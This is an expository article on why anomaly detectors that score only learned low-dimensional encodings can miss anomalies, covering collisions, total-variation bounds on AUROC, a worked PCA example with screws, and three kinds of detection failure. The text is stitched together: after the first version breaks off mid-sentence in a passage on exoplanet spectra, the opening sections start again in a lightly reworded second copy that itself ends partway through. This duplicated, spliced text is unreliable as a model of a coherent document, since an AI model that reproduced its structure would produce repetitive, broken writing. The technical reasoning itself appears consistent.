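# Limits of anomaly detection on learned low-dimensional representations

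## What an encoding discards and why a detector cannot recover it

Anomaly detection is the task of finding the few inputs in a large set that differ from the rest in a way somebody cares about, such as a cracked bottle on a production line, a fraudulent payment, or a pump that is about to fail. Anomalous examples are usually scarce and varied, while ordinary ones are plentiful, so engineers commonly train a detector on ordinary examples alone to flag whatever is unlike them. Raw inputs are hard to compare directly. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and the distance between the pixel values of two photographs often depends more on lighting and position than on whether the object in them is defective. Many detectors therefore use a neural network to compress the input into a short vector, then use a simpler procedure to measure how far that vector lies from the vectors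 of ordinary inputs.

This design has often worked well, but if the compression discards whatever makes an input unusual, the resulting vector looks ordinary, and no detector that sees only the vector can flag the input reliably, however sophisticated it is. This is easy to show. It is harder to work out which inputs are affected and which of the resulting errors a better detector could still avoid.

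### Terms

In a factory that photographs every screw it makes, engineers might train a detector on photographs of defect-free screws. These photographs are the normal data. An anomaly is an input that differs from the normal data in a way the user cares about, such as a photograph of a screw with a damaged thread. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is any input from a different distribution than the training data. A photograph of a defect-free screw under a new lamp is OOD, but it is an anomaly only if the factory wants to detect lighting changes.

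An encoder g is a learned function that maps a photograph x to its encoding g(x), a vector of d numbers, where d is much smaller than the number n of pixel values. The code of an autoencoder, the features inside an image classifier and the activations inside a language model are all encodings. Some systems also have a decoder h, which maps the encoding back to an image h(g(x)). An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the output image resembles the input. The distance between the two images is the reconstruction error. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) defines it as the squared difference averaged over the coordinates of the input.

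An anomaly score is a number that should be higher for anomalies than for normal inputs, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A score of the form s(g(x)) is called encoding-only because it depends only on the encoding g(x). The reconstruction error is not encoding-only, because computing it also requires the original photograph.

At each threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of anomalies that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, and the ROC curve plots one against the other. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting half. This follows from the integral form of the area, which *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) writes out and which averages, over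 the normal inputs, the share of anomalies that score higher than each one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every anomaly scores higher than every normal input. Another common metric, FPR@95, is the error rate on one class at the threshold that accepts 95% of the other. Lower is always better, but papers differ on which class is which, so the number means little unless the convention is stated.

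The Mahalanobis distance, a standard encoding-only score, is the distance from the mean of the normal encodings, with each direction scaled by how much those encodings vary along it. If μ is that mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal encodings, the squared distance of an encoding z is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ). When the coordinates are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, with each deviation measured in standard deviations.

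Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, applied this distance to factory inspection. Their images came from MVTec AD, a public set of photographs of industrial objects and textures, some with defects. They passed these through networks already trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and estimated μ and Σ from the defect-free images alone. With features from one layer of a mid-sized network, the distance reached an AUROC of 0.967, averaged over the set's 15 categories.

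If normal encodings follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the length of the encoding. An engineer can then calculate the threshold from the false-positive rate the factory will tolerate. But when Rippel and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.3%, they got 13.5% with a small network and 44.7% with a larger one, even after adding altered copies of the training images. The larger network has longer encodings, and estimating a covariance matrix of that size requires more defect-free images than MVTec AD has. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC, which depends only on how it ranks images, and still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

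### Collisions

Suppose an encoder g gives a screw with a damaged thread, a, and a sound screw, x, the same encoding, so that g(a) = g(x). Then s(g(a)) = s(g(x)) for every scoring function s, whether s is a Mahalanobis distance, a distance to the nearest normal encoding, a density model or a further neural network with unlimited training data. Any threshold therefore flags both screws or neither. If the score involves a random element, both screws have the same chance of being flagged.

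Such collisions must exist whenever a continuous encoder maps n dimensions to fewer than n. Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem, published in 1912, rules out a continuous one-to-one map from an open region of n-dimensional space into a space of lower dimension, and the usual building blocks of neural networks are continuous. For a linear encoder, one can describe the collisions exactly. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the data to perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance and keeps the first d. Inputs that share a PCA encoding form a flat set of n − d dimensions that extends infinitely in every one of its directions. With 1,000 input coordinates and 10 components, each encoding corresponds to a 990-dimensional set of inputs.

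Such detectors can still be useful. The theorem guarantees only that some inputs collide, and these might all be images of static that no camera will ever produce. Normal data seldom fill the input space. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025), a work on particle physics, treats them as a curved surface of k dimensions inside the n-dimensional input space. An encoding with k dimensions or somewhat more can then keep all normal inputs apart. The extra dimensions may be needed because a closed surface such as a sphere does not fit into a flat space of its own dimension without tearing. However, some points off the surface still collide with points on it, and many anomalies lie off the surface.

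A larger encoding does not necessarily solve the problem. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* points out that, for scores based on reconstruction error, extra dimensions make outliers easier to represent and so harder to detect. It predicts the best results when the encoding has exactly as many dimensions as the surface the data lie on. Extra dimensions also don't guarantee that different inputs remain distinct, since a network layer that sets all negative values to zero can merge them even if its output is longer than its input.

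Digital photographs are finite in number, so an encoder could in principle keep them all apart, with differences in the tenth decimal place. Such differences are of little help in detecting damage, because a score that flagged them would also flag equally small differences among sound screws. Detection depends in practice on whether a damaged screw's encoding falls where the encodings of sound screws are common, and this cannot be deduced from a theorem about dimensions. The 2020 review *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* states that methods which extract features first and score them afterwards assume that the features preserve the information separating anomalies from normal inputs. That assumption has to be checked against the anomalies of interest.

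### Overlap between distributions

Exact collisions are a limiting case. More often, the encodings of damaged and sound screws overlap only partly. To quantify how much this limits detection, let T be the total variation distance between the two distributions of encodings, which is the largest difference, over all sets of encodings, between the probability that a damaged screw's encoding falls in the set and the probability that a sound screw's does. T is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

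For any encoding-only detector, the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most T. The two rates are the probabilities that the encoding falls in the set that sets off the alarm, under each of the two distributions, and T is by definition the largest difference that any set can produce. The bound also holds for detectors that raise the alarm at random with some probability. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, bases an analysis of software that flags AI-written essays on this inequality.

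Further processing cannot raise T. If a second network transforms the encodings, every set of its outputs corresponds to the set of encodings that produce those outputs, so any division of the inputs based on its outputs could already be made from the encodings. For the same reason, T for the encodings is at most T for the raw photographs.

The bound on the two rates gives a bound on the AUROC. Write u for the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is at most u + T, and it cannot exceed 1. So the ROC curve lies under the sloping line u + T until u reaches 1 − T, and under the horizontal line at 1 from there on. The area under the sloping part is (1 − T)²/2 + T(1 − T), the area under the horizontal part is T, and the sum simplifies to

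AUROC ≤ 1/2 + T − T²/2.

With T = 0.2, the ceiling on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector catches at most 25% of the anomalies, and to catch 95% of them it must raise false alarms on at least 75% of the normal inputs. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the same expression as the AUROC of the best possible detector, but in general even the best detector may not reach it. For two bell curves of equal width with T = 0.2, for example, the best attainable AUROC is about 0.64.

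Testing more samples can help when the encodings of normal and damaged screws overlap only partly. If a faulty machine spoils a whole batch, the inspector can pool the evidence from many screws. Garland cites the result that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to 1/T². When T = 0, no number of samples is enough, because the encodings of damaged screws follow exactly the same distribution as those of normal ones.

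T also depends on the mix of anomalies, so an aggregate figure can mislead. Suppose a test set contains ten kinds of defect in equal numbers, and the encoding separates nine of them perfectly from sound screws but makes the tenth indistinguishable from them. The best possible anomaly score computed from that encoding has an AUROC of 0.95, which most people would call very good, yet it ranks the tenth kind no better than chance. Garland applies the inequality separately to each subgroup of writers for a similar reason, and evaluators of a detector can do the same for each kind of defect.

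The usual way to estimate T is an oracle test, which trains a classifier on labelled examples to tell the encodings of anomalies from normal ones. It is called an oracle because it has information about anomalies that the detector will not have in use. If the classifier reaches accuracy â on equal numbers of both, then T is at least 2â − 1, as Garland notes, so an accuracy of 60% on fresh examples puts T at about 0.2 or more. Low accuracy does not show that T is small, because the classifier may be weak. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, train a linear oracle on the features of image classifiers and call the shortfall of its AUROC from 1 an irreducible error. That seems too strong, since a curved boundary might separate encodings that a straight one cannot. An oracle's failure is reasonable evidence that T is small, though,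 when the oracle has plenty of data and a flexible model.

*Signal-Aware Contrastive Latent Spaces for Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that a six-dimensional encoding of particle collisions kept most of the information needed to classify them. Boosted decision trees given only this encoding sorted collision events into their types almost as well as a large network trained directly on the task, with the share of correct answers per type only about 5% lower. The result holds for the event types tested, but could be quite different for a type that nobody thought to include.

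### A worked example

Suppose three independent Gaussian measurements describe each screw, written as deviations from their averages: the position of the screw in the frame, with a standard deviation of 10; the brightness of the photograph, with a standard deviation of 5; and the depth of the thread, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances are 100, 25 and 0.01, so the first two measurements account for more than 99.99% of the total variance, and PCA with two components keeps them and drops thread depth.

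Suppose a screw has the measurements (3, 2, 4). Its position and brightness are unremarkable, but its thread is 40 standard deviations from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance of its encoding is (3/10)² + (2/5)² = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. With two Gaussian coordinates, the chance that a normal input has a squared distance above q is e^(−q/2), which is 0.88 for q = 0.25. By this score, the ruined screw is more central than 88% of sound ones. No score computed only from the encoding can distinguish it from a sound screw with position 3 and brightness 2.

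The reconstruction error distinguishes the defective screw from a sound one. The encoding omits the thread, so the decoder outputs the average thread value. The squared error, summed over coordinates, is therefore 4² = 16 for the defective screw, compared with an average of 0.01 for sound screws.

A screw with the measurements (100, 0, 0) is the opposite case. It lies ten standard deviations from the usual position, perhaps because it fell off its holder. Its squared distance in the encoding is 100, and the probability that a normal input would exceed this is about 2 in 10²². Its reconstruction error is exactly 0, lower than that of practically every sound screw, because the decoder reproduces the position exactly, however extreme it is.

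| Input | Squared Mahalanobis distance in the encoding | Squared reconstruction error | Squared Mahalanobis distance over all three measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound screw, on average | 2 | 0.01 | 3 |
| (3, 2, 4) | 0.25 | 16 | 1,600.25 |
| (100, 0, 0) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Each score alone completely misses one of the two screws. Bouman and Heskes prove that reconstruction error has this problem for PCA in general, because inputs arbitrarily far from all the training data can have zero error. They also show similar behaviour in non-linear autoencoders.

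Reconstruction error works well when PCA drops only one coordinate. Suppose instead that PCA drops 1,000 coordinates, of which 999 have a standard deviation of 1 and one, the thread, has a standard deviation of 0.1. A thread that is off by 2 is still off by 20 standard deviations, but it adds only 2² = 4 to the squared reconstruction error. For sound screws, that error averages about 999 and has a standard deviation of √(2 × 999), or about 45. An extra 4 is small compared with this variation, so the AUROC is only about 0.525. If the engineer instead divides each dropped coordinate's deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation before squaring, the same fault adds (2/0.1)² = 400 to a sum whose standard deviation is again about 45, and the detector separates the damaged screws almost perfectly.

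*SubspaceAD* (2026), a method for inspection with only a few defect-free images, uses the unscaled score. It fits PCA to the features of small image patches and scores a new patch by the squared length of its residual, the part of the feature vector outside the components it keeps. This score is right if the noise in the residual is equally strong in every direction, as the method's statistical model assumes. When one dropped direction is ten times quieter than the others, that assumption is false, and noise in the other directions hides the damaged thread. The simplification may still be sensible, since estimating a separate variance for each dropped direction takes more images than a few-shot method has.

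Valla, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2025), in *Abnormal component analysis*, run a similar simulation in ten dimensions. They generate 1,000 points and place the 5% that are anomalies along the last principal component of the normal data, further out by Mahalanobis distance than any normal point. A plot of the first two principal components does not show the anomalies. An autoencoder with a two-number code does no better on the same data, and its reconstruction error also fails to single them out in this experiment. They defend placing the anomalies in a direction that PCA discards on the grounds that preprocessing data with PCA is common, and that most tools applied afterwards miss anomalies in any omitted component. They add that the anomalies need not lie along a single omitted component. If several coordinates are correlated, a few anomalies along the average of k + 1 of them can escape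 notice in any k-dimensional projection.

### Three kinds of failure

The example contains three different failures, and they call for different remedies.

When an encoder discards the information that makes an input anomalous, the input gets an encoding that a normal input could have, as happens with the screw at (3, 2, 4). No score computed from that encoding alone can tell the two apart, so the engineer has to change the encoder or check the original input.

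Reconstruction error compares the input with the decoder's output, so it can reveal some anomalies that the encoding discards. If an anomalous image a and its normal counterpart x have the same encoding, the decoder produces the same image for both. By the triangle inequality, the reconstruction error of a is then at least the distance between a and x minus the reconstruction error of x. So if that distance is large compared with the decoder's usual error, a must have an unusually large reconstruction error. But a hairline crack changes only a handful of pixels, so the distance may be smaller than the usual error, and the bound then doesn't guarantee detection.

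A reconstructed anomaly is one that the decoder rebuilds well, so its reconstruction error is low, like the screw at (100, 0, 0). Such an anomaly can often still be detected from its encoding. The screw's encoding preserves its displacement, which a Mahalanobis distance detects. This approach fails only if the anomaly's encoding also lies among normal ones. If the decoder is accurate on normal inputs, an anomaly far from all of them cannot have both exactly the same encoding as a normal input and a low reconstruction error, by the same triangle inequality. However, its encoding can be very close to a normal one while the error stays low if the decoder's output changes steeply between neighbouring encodings.

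An outweighed anomaly changes the score by less than normal variation does, as the damaged thread does among 1,000 dropped coordinates. The information is present in the vector that the engineer scores, whether that is the encoding or the residual, so a better weighting of the same vector can make the anomaly detectable.

The inspection results of Rippel and colleagues show how much such a change can improve detection on real images. On the same layer of features, the plain distance from the normal mean reached an AUROC of 0.829. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation raised it to 0.851, and the full Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between features, raised it to 0.967. On the features of all layers together, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.952, while a one-class support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary around the normal encodings, reached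 0.781. Someone who had tried only the plain distance or the support vector machine might well have blamed the encoding for the weaker detection.

Even when a repair exists, the engineer may need anomalies to learn from in order to find it. Li and colleagues describe two sources of error in classifier features. The features may not differ between OOD and training inputs, which corresponds closely to a discarded anomaly, or irrelevant features may swamp the ones that do differ, which corresponds closely to an outweighed anomaly. When they restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the principal components that suited a given OOD test set, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but components chosen for one test set made detection worse on others. Similarly, a weighting that helps detect damaged threads may make rust harder to detect, and the engineer cannot tell from normal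 data alone which defect to prepare for. The Mahalanobis distance is then a reasonable default because it gives every direction the same weight relative to its normal variation, though it is not optimal for any particular defect.

### What training keeps and what it drops

Training determines what information an encoder discards, and in the two most common cases what it discards is roughly predictable.

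Training for reconstruction tends to drop the directions in which normal data vary least. In the three-measurement example, dropping the thread adds 0.01 to the average squared error per screw, dropping the brightness adds 25, and dropping the position adds 100, so an encoder limited to two numbers drops the thread. A linear autoencoder at its optimum keeps the space of the leading principal components, as Bouman and Heskes note. Non-linear autoencoders fit curved surfaces where PCA fits flat ones, but discarding variation adds to their error in the same way.

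A direction may have low variance because it matters. A factory has good reasons to control the depth of a thread tightly and let the brightness of the photograph drift, but a training objective based on squared error does not take those reasons into account. *A Multi-Scale A Contrario method for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that in industrial photographs the first principal components hold the overall colour and texture, while defects, which are small and local, show mostly in the last ones. In its example, a defect that is very hard to see in any of the five raw images stands out in the last three components. The method therefore relies mostly on the components that PCA users ordinarily discard.

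Rippel and colleagues removed the lowest-variance principal components from their features. When the removed components together held only 1% of the variance in normal images, the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.934, and when they held 5%, it fell to 0.871. Keeping only the components with the last 1% of the variance gave an AUROC of 0.961, within the statistical error of the full result. Nearly everything that mattered for detecting defects was therefore in the components that a conventional reduction to "99% of the variance" deletes. Keeping only the last 0.01%, on average about 16 of the 272 features, lowered the AUROC to 0.896.

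These components came from a network pretrained on about a million varied photographs. The network could learn them, despite their small variance on pictures of screws and pills, because they varied widely in its training data. Rippel and colleagues conjecture that an encoder trained from scratch on only defect-free images would have had little chance to learn them. Their comparison with an autoencoder is consistent with this but does not isolate the cause, since the two systems also differ in size and how they compute the anomaly score.

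Training a network for classification discards information that does not help distinguish the classes, however much it varies in the normal data. A network that distinguishes trucks from cars needs no feature for fur, so it may represent a dog much like a truck. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance on its features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, and the features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats. Similarly, a classifier trained on images from a single domain, such as one hospital's scanner, can lose the features that identify the domain, because they are the same for every class.

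In practice the loss is less complete than this reasoning implies. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) examines a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, whose encodings have 512 dimensions. A simple classifier on the first 9 principal components was right 94.1% of the time, as often as with all 512. On components 10 to 512 it was right only 20.5% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. Those 503 components are nearly useless for classification, but OOD images and adversarial images (altered slightly to mislead the network) varied more along them than normal images did, and the Mahalanobis distance can pick up this difference. The training objective does not guarantee that the difference will survive for any given anomaly, and trimming the encoding to the components useful for classification would remove it.

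Discarding information can also help. *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (2026) looks for unusual exoplanets in simulated or measured spectra of light that has passed through their atmospheres. It compares standard detectors run on the full spectra with the same detectors run on an autoencoder's short encoding of them.

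## What an encoding discards and why a detector cannot recover it

Anomaly detection means finding the few inputs in a large set that differ from the rest in a way somebody cares about, such as a cracked bottle on a production line, a fraudulent payment, or a pump that is about to fail. Anomalies are usually scarce and varied, while ordinary examples are plentiful, so engineers commonly train a detector on ordinary examples alone and let it flag whatever is unlike them. This is difficult with raw inputs. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and the plain distance between two photographs often depends more on lighting and position than on whether the object is defective. Many detectors therefore use a neural network to compress the input into a short vector, then use a simpler procedure to measure how far that vector lies from the vectors of ordinary inputs.

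This design has been quite successful, but it has a built-in limit. If the encoding discards the aspect in which an input is unusual, the remaining vector is ordinary, and even a sophisticated detector cannot use it to identify the input as an anomaly. The argument is short, but it is harder to work out which inputs are affected and which of the resulting errors a better detector could still avoid.

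### Terms

Suppose a factory photographs every screw it makes, and engineers train a detector on photographs of screws without defects. These photographs are the normal data. An anomaly is an input that differs from the normal data in a way the user cares about, such as a photograph of a screw with a damaged thread. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. A photograph of a defect-free screw under a new lamp is OOD, but it is an anomaly only if the factory wants to detect lighting changes.

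An encoder g is a learned function that maps a photograph x to its encoding g(x), a vector of d numbers, where d is much smaller than the number n of pixel values. The code of an autoencoder, the features inside an image classifier and the activations inside a language model are all encodings. Some systems also have a decoder h, which maps the encoding back to an image h(g(x)). An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the output image resembles the input. The reconstruction error is the distance between the two images, which *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) defines as the squared difference averaged over the coordinates of the input.

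An anomaly score is a number that should be higher for anomalies than for normal inputs, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. An encoding-only score has the form s(g(x)), so it depends on the input x only through its encoding g(x). The reconstruction error is not encoding-only, because computing it also requires the original photograph.

Each threshold has a true-positive rate, the share of anomalies that score above it, and a false-positive rate, the share of normal inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, and the ROC curve plots one against the other. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting half. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) writes the area as an integral, which shows why: it is the share of anomalies that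 score above a normal input, averaged over the normal inputs. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every anomaly scores higher than every normal input. FPR@95, also common, is the error rate on one class at the threshold that accepts 95% of the other. Lower is always better, but papers differ on which class is which, so the number means little unless the convention is stated.

The Mahalanobis distance, a standard encoding-only score, is an encoding's distance from the mean of the normal encodings, with each direction scaled by its variation in normal data. If μ is that mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal encodings, the squared distance of an encoding z is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ). When the coordinates are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, with each deviation measured in standard deviations before squaring.

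Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, applied this distance to factory inspection. They took networks trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet and ran them on MVTec AD, a public set of photographs of industrial objects and textures, some with defects. They estimated μ and Σ from the defect-free images alone. On one layer of a mid-sized network, the distance reached a mean AUROC of 0.967 across the dataset's 15 categories.

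If normal encodings follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so an engineer can calculate the threshold from the factory's acceptable false-alarm rate. But when Rippel and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.3%, they got 13.5% with a small network and 44.7% with a larger one, even after adding altered copies of the training images to the training set. They suspect that the larger network needs more defect-free images than MVTec AD contains. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC, which measures only how well it ranks images, and still have an unusable false-alarm rate.

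### Collisions

Suppose a screw with a damaged thread, a, and a sound screw, x, have the same encoding, g(a) = g(x). Then every scoring function s gives them the same score, s(g(a)) = s(g(x)), whether s is a Mahalanobis distance, a distance to the nearest normal encoding, a density model or another neural network with unlimited training data. Any threshold therefore flags both screws or neither. If the score involves a random element, both screws have the same chance of being flagged.

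Such collisions must exist whenever a continuous encoder maps n dimensions to fewer than n. Brouwer's 1912 invariance of domain theorem rules out a continuous one-to-one map from an open region of n-dimensional space into a space of lower dimension, and the usual building blocks of neural networks are continuous. For a linear encoder such as principal component analysis (PCA), one can describe the collisions exactly. PCA rotates the data to perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance and keeps the first d. All the inputs that share an encoding form a flat set of n − d dimensions. With 1,000 input coordinates and 10 components, a 990-dimensional set of inputs shares each encoding, and the set extends to infinity in every one of its directions.

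Such a detector can still be useful. The theorem guarantees only that some inputs collide, and these might all be images of static that no camera will ever produce. Normal data seldom fill the input space. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025), a particle physics paper, treats them as a curved surface of k dimensions inside the n-dimensional input space. An encoding with k dimensions or somewhat more can then keep all normal inputs apart. The extra dimensions are needed for a closed surface such as a sphere, which does not fit into a flat space of its own dimension without tearing. Points off the surface can still collide with points on it, and many anomalies lie off the surface.

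According to *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders*, adding dimensions to the encoding makes outliers easier to represent and so harder to detect with scores based on reconstruction error. Such scores may be expected to work best when the encoding has exactly as many dimensions as the surface. A larger encoding can also still map different inputs to the same output, because a network layer that sets all negative values to zero can merge inputs even if its output is longer than its input.

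Because digital photographs are finite in number, an encoder could in principle keep them all apart, with differences in the tenth decimal place. But a score that raised alarms on such small differences would probably also raise them on equally small differences among sound screws. Detection therefore depends in practice on whether a damaged screw's encoding falls outside the region where the encodings of sound screws are common, which cannot be settled by a theorem about dimensions. According to the review *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020), methods that extract features first and score them afterwards assume that the features preserve the information that separates anomalies from normal inputs. That assumption has to be checked against the anomalies of interest.

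### Overlap between distributions

Exact collisions are a limiting case. More often, the encodings of damaged and sound screws partly overlap, and we can quantify how much the overlap limits a detector. Let T be the total variation distance between the two distributions of encodings, which is the largest difference, over all possible sets of encodings, between the probability that an anomaly's encoding falls in the set and the probability that a normal one does. T is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap.

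For any encoding-only detector, the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most T. The two rates are the probabilities, under the two distributions, of the set of encodings that trigger the alarm, and T is the largest difference in probability that any set can produce. The inequality also holds for detectors that raise the alarm with some probability. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, bases an analysis of software that flags AI-written essays on this inequality.

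Further processing cannot raise T. If a second network transforms the encodings, each set of its outputs corresponds to the set of encodings that it maps there, so any division of the inputs based on its outputs could already be made from the encodings. The same reasoning applies to the first network, so T for the encodings is at most T for the raw photographs.

The bound on the two rates gives a bound on the AUROC. Write u for the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is at most u + T, and it cannot exceed 1. So the ROC curve lies under the sloping line u + T until u reaches 1 − T, and under the horizontal line at 1 from there on. The area under the sloping part is (1 − T)²/2 + T(1 − T), the area under the horizontal part is T, and the sum simplifies to

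AUROC ≤ 1/2 + T − T²/2.

With T = 0.2, the AUROC ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector catches at most 25% of the anomalies, and to catch 95% of them it must raise false alarms on at least 75% of the normal inputs. In general, even the best detector may not reach this AUROC ceiling, although *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the same expression as the best detector's AUROC. For two bell curves of equal width with T = 0.2, the best attainable AUROC is about 0.64.

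Repetition can help when the overlap is partial. If a faulty machine spoils a whole batch, the inspector can pool evidence from many screws. Garland cites the result that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to 1/T². When T = 0, no number of samples is enough, because the encodings of damaged screws follow exactly the same distribution as those of normal screws.

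T also depends on the mix of anomalies, so an aggregate figure can be misleading. Suppose a test set contains ten kinds of defect in equal numbers, and the encoding separates nine of them perfectly from sound screws but retains no trace of the tenth. The best possible score on that encoding has an AUROC of 0.95, which most people would call very good, yet it ranks the tenth kind no better than chance. Garland applies the inequality separately to each subgroup of writers for a similar reason, and an evaluator can do the same for each kind of defect.

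The usual way to estimate T is an oracle test, which trains a classifier to tell the encodings of labelled anomalies from normal ones. It is called an oracle because the classifier has information about anomalies that the detector will not have in use. If the classifier reaches accuracy â on equal numbers of both, then T is at least 2â − 1, as Garland notes, so an accuracy of 60% on fresh examples puts T at about 0.2 or more. Low accuracy does not show that T is small, because the classifier may be weak. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, train a linear oracle on the features of image classifiers and call the shortfall of its AUROC from 1 an irreducible error. That seems too strong, since a curved boundary might separate what a straight one cannot, but the shortfall is reasonable evidence of irreducible error if a flexible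 oracle with plenty of data also fails.

An encoding with few dimensions can still preserve differences between types of data. *Signal-Aware Contrastive Latent Spaces for Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an example from particle physics, in which boosted decision trees classified events from a six-dimensional encoding almost as well as a large network trained directly on the task. Accuracy per event type was only about 5% lower. This result applies to the event types tested, and could be quite different for a type that was not included.

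### A worked example

Suppose we describe each screw with three independent Gaussian measurements, each written as a deviation from its average. The screw's position in the frame has a standard deviation of 10, the photograph's brightness has one of 5, and the thread's depth has one of 0.1. The variances are 100, 25 and 0.01, so position and brightness account for more than 99.99% of the total variance, and PCA with two components keeps them and drops thread depth.

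A defective screw has the measurements (3, 2, 4). Its position and brightness are typical, but its thread measurement is 40 standard deviations from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance of its encoding is (3/10)² + (2/5)² = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. With two Gaussian coordinates, a normal input has a squared distance above q with probability e^(−q/2), which is 0.88 for q = 0.25. By this score, the defective screw is more central than 88% of sound ones. No other score computed from the encoding alone could distinguish it from a sound screw with position 3 and brightness 2.

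The reconstruction error differs between those two screws. The encoding contains nothing about the thread, so the decoder fills in the average. The squared error, summed over coordinates, is 4² = 16 for the defective screw, compared with an average of 0.01 for sound screws.

A screw with the measurements (100, 0, 0) is the reverse case. It lies ten standard deviations from the usual position, perhaps because it fell off its holder. Its squared distance in the encoding is 100, which a normal input would exceed with a probability of about 2 in 10²². Its reconstruction error is 0, lower than that of almost every normal screw, because the decoder reproduces the position perfectly however extreme it is.

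| Input | Squared Mahalanobis distance in the encoding | Squared reconstruction error | Squared Mahalanobis distance over all three measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound screw, on average | 2 | 0.01 | 3 |
| (3, 2, 4) | 0.25 | 16 | 1,600.25 |
| (100, 0, 0) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Either score alone completely misses one of the two screws. Bouman and Heskes prove that this failure of reconstruction error is general for PCA, where inputs arbitrarily far from all the training data can have zero error. They also show similar behaviour in non-linear autoencoders.

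With a single dropped coordinate, the fault dominates the reconstruction error. Suppose instead that PCA drops 1,000 coordinates, of which 999 have standard deviation 1 and the last, the thread, has standard deviation 0.1. A thread that is off by 2 is still 20 standard deviations off, but it adds only 2² = 4 to the squared reconstruction error. For sound screws, that error averages about 999 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 999), about 45, so an extra 4 is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and the AUROC is about 0.525. If the engineer divides each leftover deviation by its own standard deviation before squaring, the same fault adds (2/0.1)² = 400 to a sum whose standard deviation is again about 45, and the detector separates the damaged screws from the sound ones almost perfectly.

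*SubspaceAD* (2026), a method for inspection with only a few defect-free images, uses the unscaled version. It fits PCA to the features of small image patches and scores a new patch by its squared residual, the part of the feature vector outside the components it keeps. This is the right score if the residual is noise of equal strength in every direction, as the underlying statistical model assumes. When one dropped direction is ten times less noisy than the others, that assumption is wrong and the score hides the damaged thread. The simplification may still be sensible, because estimating a separate variance for each dropped direction takes more images than a few-shot method has.

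Valla, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2025), in *Abnormal component analysis*, run a simulation of the same kind in ten dimensions. They generate 1,000 points, of which 5% are anomalies, and centre the anomalies along the last principal component of the normal data, at 1.25 times the largest Mahalanobis distance of any normal point. A plot of the first two principal components does not show the anomalies. An autoencoder's two-number code does not show them either, and in that experiment its reconstruction error also fails to single them out. The anomalies lie exactly in the direction that PCA ranks last, which might make the set-up seem rigged. Valla and colleagues reply that analysts often preprocess data with PCA, and that most later tools miss anomalies in any component left out of the reduced space. Anomalies can also be missed when they do not lie along a single omitted component. If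 several coordinates are correlated, a few anomalies that lie along the average of k + 1 of them can escape notice in any k-dimensional projection.

### Three kinds of failure

The example contains three different failures, and they call for different remedies.

When an encoder discards an anomaly, it encodes the input as it would a normal one, as with the screw at (3, 2, 4). A better score on the same encoding cannot detect the anomaly, so the engineer has to change the encoder or examine the input again.

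Reconstruction error can reveal some anomalies that the encoding discards. Suppose an anomalous image a and its normal counterpart x have the same encoding. The decoder then produces the same image for both, so by the triangle inequality, the reconstruction error of a is at least the distance between a and x minus the reconstruction error of x. If that distance is large compared with the decoder's usual error, the reconstruction error of a must be unusually large too. But a hairline crack changes only a few pixels, so the distance between a and x may be smaller than the usual reconstruction error, in which case the bound doesn't guarantee detection.

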